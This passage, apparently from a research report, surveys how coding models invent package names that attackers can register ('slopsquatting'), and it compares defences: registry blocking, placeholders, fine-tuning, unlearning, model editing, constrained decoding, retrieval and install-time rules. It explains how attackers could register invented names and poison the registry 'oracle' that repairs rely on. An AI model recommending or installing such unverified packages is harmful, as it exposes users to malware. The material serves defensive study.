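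Watching the names also takes little work. Outsiders registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names in about six months, so someone monitoring the whole list would have had about one new package a week to inspect.

Attackers still have some advantages. They can target one profession whose questions the defender's sample hardly covers, or switch to another name for free when a registry removes a package. Defenders have to repeat their work after every update. But these advantages seem smaller than the saying suggests for companies that keep logs, and smaller still for registries.

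### What to do with the list

A company can block the names on its own package server without asking anyone, and a model developer can use them to fix the model. Spracklen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, and all four replied that they would take the research into account for future models.

Only a registry can protect everyone, so defenders should give it the full list privately. PyPI's *Name Retention* policy allows its maintainers to declare names unavailable for security reasons. *PEP 752*, a discussion of reserved name prefixes on PyPI, quotes the example of "requirements.txt". Programmers who want to install everything listed in that file often forget part of the command and request a package of that name, so PyPI's administrators have prohibited it. According to the same discussion, PyPI also refuses names that are too similar to existing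 projects or that match standard library modules. These rules had already blocked most of the Python names that Churilov reported.

If a registry prohibits a name, there is no package for anyone to maintain or hijack. But the registry has to act on the report, and a legitimate project that wants the name has to ask the registry for it. Churilov found no suitable way to report names to npm.

The alternative is defensive registration. Anyone can do it immediately, and it protects users of every model, including old ones that nobody will repair. A placeholder can also tell people what went wrong. chris.partridge.tech's *Typosquatting NLTK on PyPI* describes one for "ntlk", a common misspelling of the language-processing package "nltk". It stopped the installation and gave the correct command. In about seven months it counted 28,839 attempted installations from 10,938 internet addresses, or roughly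 135 a day. Those attempts came from typing errors, but a placeholder for an invented name would work the same way.

PyPI then removed the package because its rules forbid even harmless typosquatting, and it prohibited the name. The author thinks PyPI was right, because an attacker who took over the account could have turned the placeholder into malware. Under its name retention policy, PyPI also treats empty packages as squatting and will remove them.

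Spracklen and colleagues considered publishing empty packages under some of the invented names to see whether people installed them. They decided against it because it would have been misleading, harmed the integrity of the registry, wasted resources and possibly broken the terms of service. An empty package can also hide the error it is meant to guard against, as Lanyado's "huggingface-cli" did with the faulty command in GraphTranslator's guide. A placeholder that stops with an explanation avoids this problem.

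Registering names in bulk raises further objections. In 2026, two people began a project called SquatGuard to claim PyPI names that start with "mcp-", a common prefix for tools that connect models to other software. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, they said they wanted to protect newcomers by claiming the names before attackers noticed them. One person advised them to ask PyPI to prohibit the names instead, since mass registration breaks its rules. Another pointed out that honest developers would have to ask two strangers for a name, and that an attacker could try to persuade the pair to hand one over.

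Users also have to trust what the placeholder does. The PyPI page for one such package, *mcp-verify* (2026), says that an AI hallucination may have sent visitors there and describes the project's packages as interceptors that isolate suspicious content and try to clean up the agent's environment. Even if the intentions are good, a stranger's code is changing a machine whose owner never meant to install it.

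For most names, then, it is better to ask the registry to prohibit them. Defensive registration makes more sense for the owner of the real package, who could publish a small package under its command or import name that installs the real one. The small package has a function, so it should not count as squatting, and users already trust its owner.

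## Repairs and how probing measures them

Blocking a name protects people from that name only, and the model goes on inventing others. Repairs are meant to make the model invent fewer names. A developer can change the model, restrict the tokens it may choose, add package names to the question, or have the model check its own answer. Researchers have tested all of these with probes, but almost always on small open models, because changing a model or its choice of tokens requires a copy of it. Most of the rates below are therefore well above those of current commercial models, so the comparisons between methods are more useful than the rates.

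### Changing the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. After their 2024 test, Spracklen and colleagues removed the answers that contained invented names and fine-tuned two of the models on the remaining 560,000. The share of names that were invented fell from 16.14 to 2.66 percent for DeepSeek 6.7B and from 26.28 to 10.27 percent for CodeLlama 7B. But the models' scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with automatic tests, also fell, from 51.4 to 25.3 percent for DeepSeek and from 19.6 to 16.4 percent for CodeLlama.

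*PackMonitor* reports a second test of the same fine-tuned models. DeepSeek again lost about 27 points (72.6 to 45.7 percent), and CodeLlama did much worse than in the first test, falling from 18.3 to 4.3 percent. The models also often ignored the answer format that HFuzzer requires, so HFuzzer could not test them. The training examples may be the cause. Each one ended in a list of packages, so the models practised listing packages hundreds of thousands of times and never practised writing code.

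Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with a method they call adaptive unlearning. They started with only 20 prompts, chosen for producing many invented names.

1. The model answers each prompt several times.
2. A program looks up the package names in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training raises the probability of the tokens in real names, lowers the probability of those in invented names, and holds all other tokens close to where they were.
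4. After several passes over the same answers, the model writes new ones. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues with the new wording.

The mention-level rate of invented names fell from 21.23 to 2.56 percent for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.75 to 6.13 percent for one with 16 billion. Averaged over four coding tests, the smaller model's score rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.6 percent, but the larger model's fell from 77.4 to 73.2. A much simpler method, which only trains the model away from the invented names, lowered the larger model's rate to 13.75 percent with no loss in coding. The choice between the two methods for that model depends on whether removing another 7 or 8 points of invented names is worth losing 4 points on the coding tests.

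The changes also affected more than package names. Spracklen and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities had shifted, with zero meaning no change. For the smaller model, the shift was 1.42 for questions about packages, 0.99 for following general instructions, and 0.08 for code. They emphasize the difference between packages and code.

Model editing changes far less of the model. The method in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* finds the five weight matrices that most affect how likely the model is to choose invented names over real ones. It then trains a small correction for each, with goals much like those of adaptive unlearning. The corrections total 731 kilobytes and take about 83 seconds to train. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of invented names on new, error-prone prompts fell from 44 to 15 percent.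 HumanEval scores changed by at most 1.4 points.

In the same paper, an older editing method cut Llama 3.1's invented names to zero in a test of install commands, but the edited model also stopped naming any real packages.

### Allowing only names on a list

PackMonitor restricts what the model can write without changing the model itself. When it detects an install command in a block of code, it sets the probability of a token to zero if that token could not continue any name on an approved list. If the list contained only "numpy" and "numba", a model that had written "num" could continue only with "py" or "ba". The real list had 706,618 names from PyPI.

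With this restriction, five open models from 2023 and 2024 produced no invented names. Without it, 1.8 to 11.6 percent of their answers contained one. The restriction made answers take 7 to 28 percent longer, an increase of at most 0.6 seconds. HumanEval scores did not change, but that test was unlikely to show any harm, because it asks for functions and the restriction applies only to install commands.

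The "zero" covers only Python packages named after "pip install" in a chat answer, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out import lines, requirements files and the work of coding agents. It also depends on the list, and a listed package can still be wrong for the task. The restriction may even make that error more common. In the earlier greedy decoding example, the model chose token A although the real name began with B. Under the restriction it can't finish the invented name, so it must complete some real name that starts with A, whether or not that package suits the task. The models kept naming packages about as often as before, and nobody checked whether the replacements were useful.

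### Supplying package names with the question

Retrieval looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt. For their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues built a database of statements about the questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help answer. They then added the five most similar statements to each prompt. CodeLlama's rate of invented package names fell by about half, from 26.28 to 13.40 percent, while DeepSeek's fell only from 16.14 to 12.24 percent. Retrieval does not change the weights, so it avoids the damage of fine-tuning.

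Djire and colleagues compared retrieval with other methods that leave the weights unchanged. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. The table gives the mention-level rate averaged over the eight models.

| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% |
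| Checking its own answer | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| DoLa | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% |

The paper also gives 24.7 percent for Python with no defence, but that figure pools the names from all eight models. The 11.5 percent for retrieval matches the plain average, so 22.2 percent is the fairer comparison. The greedy row may be unreliable, because two of the eight models have identical rates with and without greedy decoding in all four languages.

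Retrieval was by far the best method for three languages and the worst for JavaScript, where it raised the rate of invented names for seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm database or its settings caused the increase. A developer who had tested retrieval only on Python would have made JavaScript users worse off.

DoLa compares the model's later layers with its earlier ones and favours tokens that gain support in the later layers, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges there. Two related methods also did worse than no defence on Python, at 24.4 and 27.6 percent. All three were designed for factual questions in ordinary language. The two DeepSeek models worsened DoLa's average the most, inventing between 54 and 91 percent of their names under it. For Mistral 7B, DoLa was slightly better than no defence in every programming language.

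Invented names are harder to repair when the request already contains one. For Python, models without a defence gave invented names in 66 to 80 percent of mentions. Retrieval reduced this to between 11 and 61 percent, depending on the model.

### Asking the model to check itself

Spracklen and colleagues also measured recall when they asked four models in 2024 whether package names were valid. Recall is the share of names in a category that a model correctly places in it. Guessing would give a recall of about 0.5.

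| Model | Recall on its own names | Recall on other models' names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama | 0.60 | 0.66 |

They then used this ability as a repair. The model judged its own list, and if it rejected a name, it had to answer again without that name, up to five times. DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.14 to 13.04 percent. CodeLlama's fell only from 26.28 to 25.51 percent, because it tended to call every name valid and so seldom had to answer again.

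Better models gain less from this repair than their recall suggests, because they invent fewer names. Suppose a model invents 50 of every 1,000 names and correctly judges 80 percent of the invented names and 80 percent of the real ones. It will catch 40 invented names but also reject 190 of the 950 real ones, so more than four in five rejections are mistakes. Each mistake makes the model answer again, and the new answer may contain an invented name.

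A lookup rejects false names more reliably than the model's own judgment does, but the second answer is often no better. In *Names Can Hurt*, a program rejected the first answer to 114 of 300 prompts and asked the model again at a higher temperature, which fixed only 28 of the 114.

### When an attacker registers the name first

PackMonitor, adaptive unlearning and the retry program all rely on a registry to determine which names are real. In their work on unlearning, Spracklen and colleagues call such a source an oracle, meaning that the repair treats its answers as correct. If an attacker has registered an invented name, the registry lists it as real, which Spracklen and colleagues call oracle poisoning.

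In adaptive unlearning, the attacker's package name moves from the group that training suppresses to the group it reinforces. The model then learns to recommend the malicious package more often than it did before the repair. The process does not detect the problem, and the measured error rate falls.

Restricting a model to listed names can also help the attacker. Suppose a model would give a real package 30 percent of the time, invented name X 50 percent and invented name Y 20 percent, and that the three begin with different tokens. If the list contains neither X nor Y, the restricted model always gives the real package. If an attacker then registers Y and the next update of the list includes it, the restriction removes only X. The remaining probabilities of 30 and 20 percent are rescaled, so the model gives the real package 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent, twice as often as it would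 give Y without the restriction.

If the retrieval database covers the whole registry, an attacker can get a package retrieved by writing a description that matches the question. Getting into a database of the 20,000 most popular packages is much harder. Self-checking does not consult the registry, so a new registration can't mislead it, but models are poor at detecting their persistent errors, as earlier sections showed.

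Few invented names would currently cause this problem, because outsiders registered only about 1 percent of those Churilov tracked for six months, but an attacker needs only one well-chosen name. A fresh copy of the registry also contains invented names that somebody registered before the probe ran.

### Rules at the moment of installation

One way to keep out names registered after probing is to use a package list fixed before anyone could have probed the model. The model-editing experiment similarly accepts a package only if it had a release before the model's training data ended, so a name registered later still counts as invented. Packages that attackers registered earlier remain on the list, so Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing it before using it for training. An old list also excludes legitimate new packages. PackMonitor's list has about 150,000 fewer names than Churilov counted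 on PyPI, and the model could not name any legitimate packages among the missing names.

An installer can avoid much of this problem by refusing packages below a minimum age, say 90 days, whatever the model recommends. This gives the registry and security companies time to find malware. In Churilov's data, half of the registered names in the unpublished group were gone within 89 days, so a 90-day rule would have blocked them. The rule has to apply to each new version, or an attacker could publish a harmless package, wait 90 days and then add the malicious code. The rule also delays urgent security fixes, so someone must be able to make exceptions. A patient attacker can wait out any fixed period, though in that time the package may attract attention and the models may change.

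Popularity is easy to check but a poor sign that an invented name is safe, because people download packages that models recommend. Lanyado's empty "huggingface-cli" package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, enough to pass many thresholds. Allowing only the 20,000 most popular packages would exclude nearly all attackers' packages, but also most legitimate specialist ones. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list of popular packages better than a plain lookup, but "blunt and reactive", since somebody has to keep it up to date.

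Ownership signals include the number of maintainers and a link to a source repository. The classifier in *Names Can Hurt* relied mostly on these two, and a simple handwritten rule using them worked just as well. The check is therefore simple to run, but an attacker can easily add a second account and a link. It would be more useful to check whether the linked repository is old and mentions the package, because an attacker can't add that mention to someone else's project.

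A person can weigh all of these signs together and judge whether the package suits the task, which none of the automatic rules can do. But Bloom Security estimates that a developer's computer installs 350 packages a month. Approving each one would mean about 16 decisions per working day, and people would soon approve them without checking. It is more practical to ask for approval only when the company has never used a package, and to show its age, owner and source, not just that it exists.

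These rules don't reduce the number of invented names, but they work even for names that no probe has found. In the estimate of installations, n × q × a, repairs to the model lower q, the share of answers containing the name, and installation rules lower a, the share of readers who install it. A company can apply the rules to every model its programmers use without access to the models themselves.

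### Testing a repair on names the probe missed

A repair that suppressed only the names a probe had found would look perfect when tested on the same answers. By the earlier estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 to 55 percent of further invented mentions would use names not yet on Churilov's list. The repair would leave all of those errors in place, and the model might replace some of the suppressed names with new inventions.

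The experiments differ in how well they guard against this. The description of the 2024 fine-tuning mentions no held-out questions. Spracklen and colleagues tested adaptive unlearning on 40 prompts that the model had not trained on, but these were rewordings of the 20 training prompts. The test can therefore show whether the repair survives a change of wording, but not whether it extends to other tasks. The repair does seem to need varied wording in training, since training on the original prompts alone left 11 to 13 percent of names invented.

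The model-editing paper has the best evidence on repairs. Each repair used 50 prompts, and the tests were progressively less similar to those prompts. Its results are averages over three models.

| Test | Invented before | Invented after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 prompts used for the repair | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
| Other error-prone prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
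| Packages used in generated code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

The repair clearly carries over to new prompts, but it weakens when the model does something other than list packages. The last row may understate the repair's effect, because the researchers used the original, unrepaired model to translate the code's import names into package names, and some of the inventions may come from that step. Full fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts carried over much less well. It reduced DeepSeek's invented share to 1.9 percent on the training prompts but only to 21 percent on the others.

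New prompts can still produce names that were in the training data. If five different questions all produce the same invented package, and three of them are in the training set, the other two don't test whether the repair works on an unfamiliar name. *Names Can Hurt* had a similar problem with its classifier, because nearly three quarters of the test entries used to compare performance across models were package names that also appeared in the training data. The paper then split the data by name, so that each package was in either the training set or the test set.

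To test a repaired model, a tester could randomly divide the invented names from a large probe into two halves, repair the model using only questions that produced names from the first half, and then test it on questions that had produced only names from the second. If the drop in how often second-half names appear is nearly as large as the drop for first-half names, the model has learned something general about which names are real. The tester must also rerun the unrepaired model on the same questions, since it would get some of them right the second time without any repair.

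The test should include questions the original model answered correctly, because a repair can introduce new errors. The model-editing tests could not detect such errors because they covered only prompts on which the model had invented names in at least three of five answers. The test questions should also go unused until the repair is finished. Spracklen and colleagues tried different numbers of rewordings in adaptive unlearning and found that six worked best. If they chose that number using the same 40 prompts that produced the final result, the result is probably somewhat too good.

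None of the repair studies reports how persistent the remaining names are, so the ones an attacker would choose may have survived. A tester could check by taking every question that still fails, rerunning it ten times as in the 2024 persistence experiment, and counting how many names come back every time before and after the repair.
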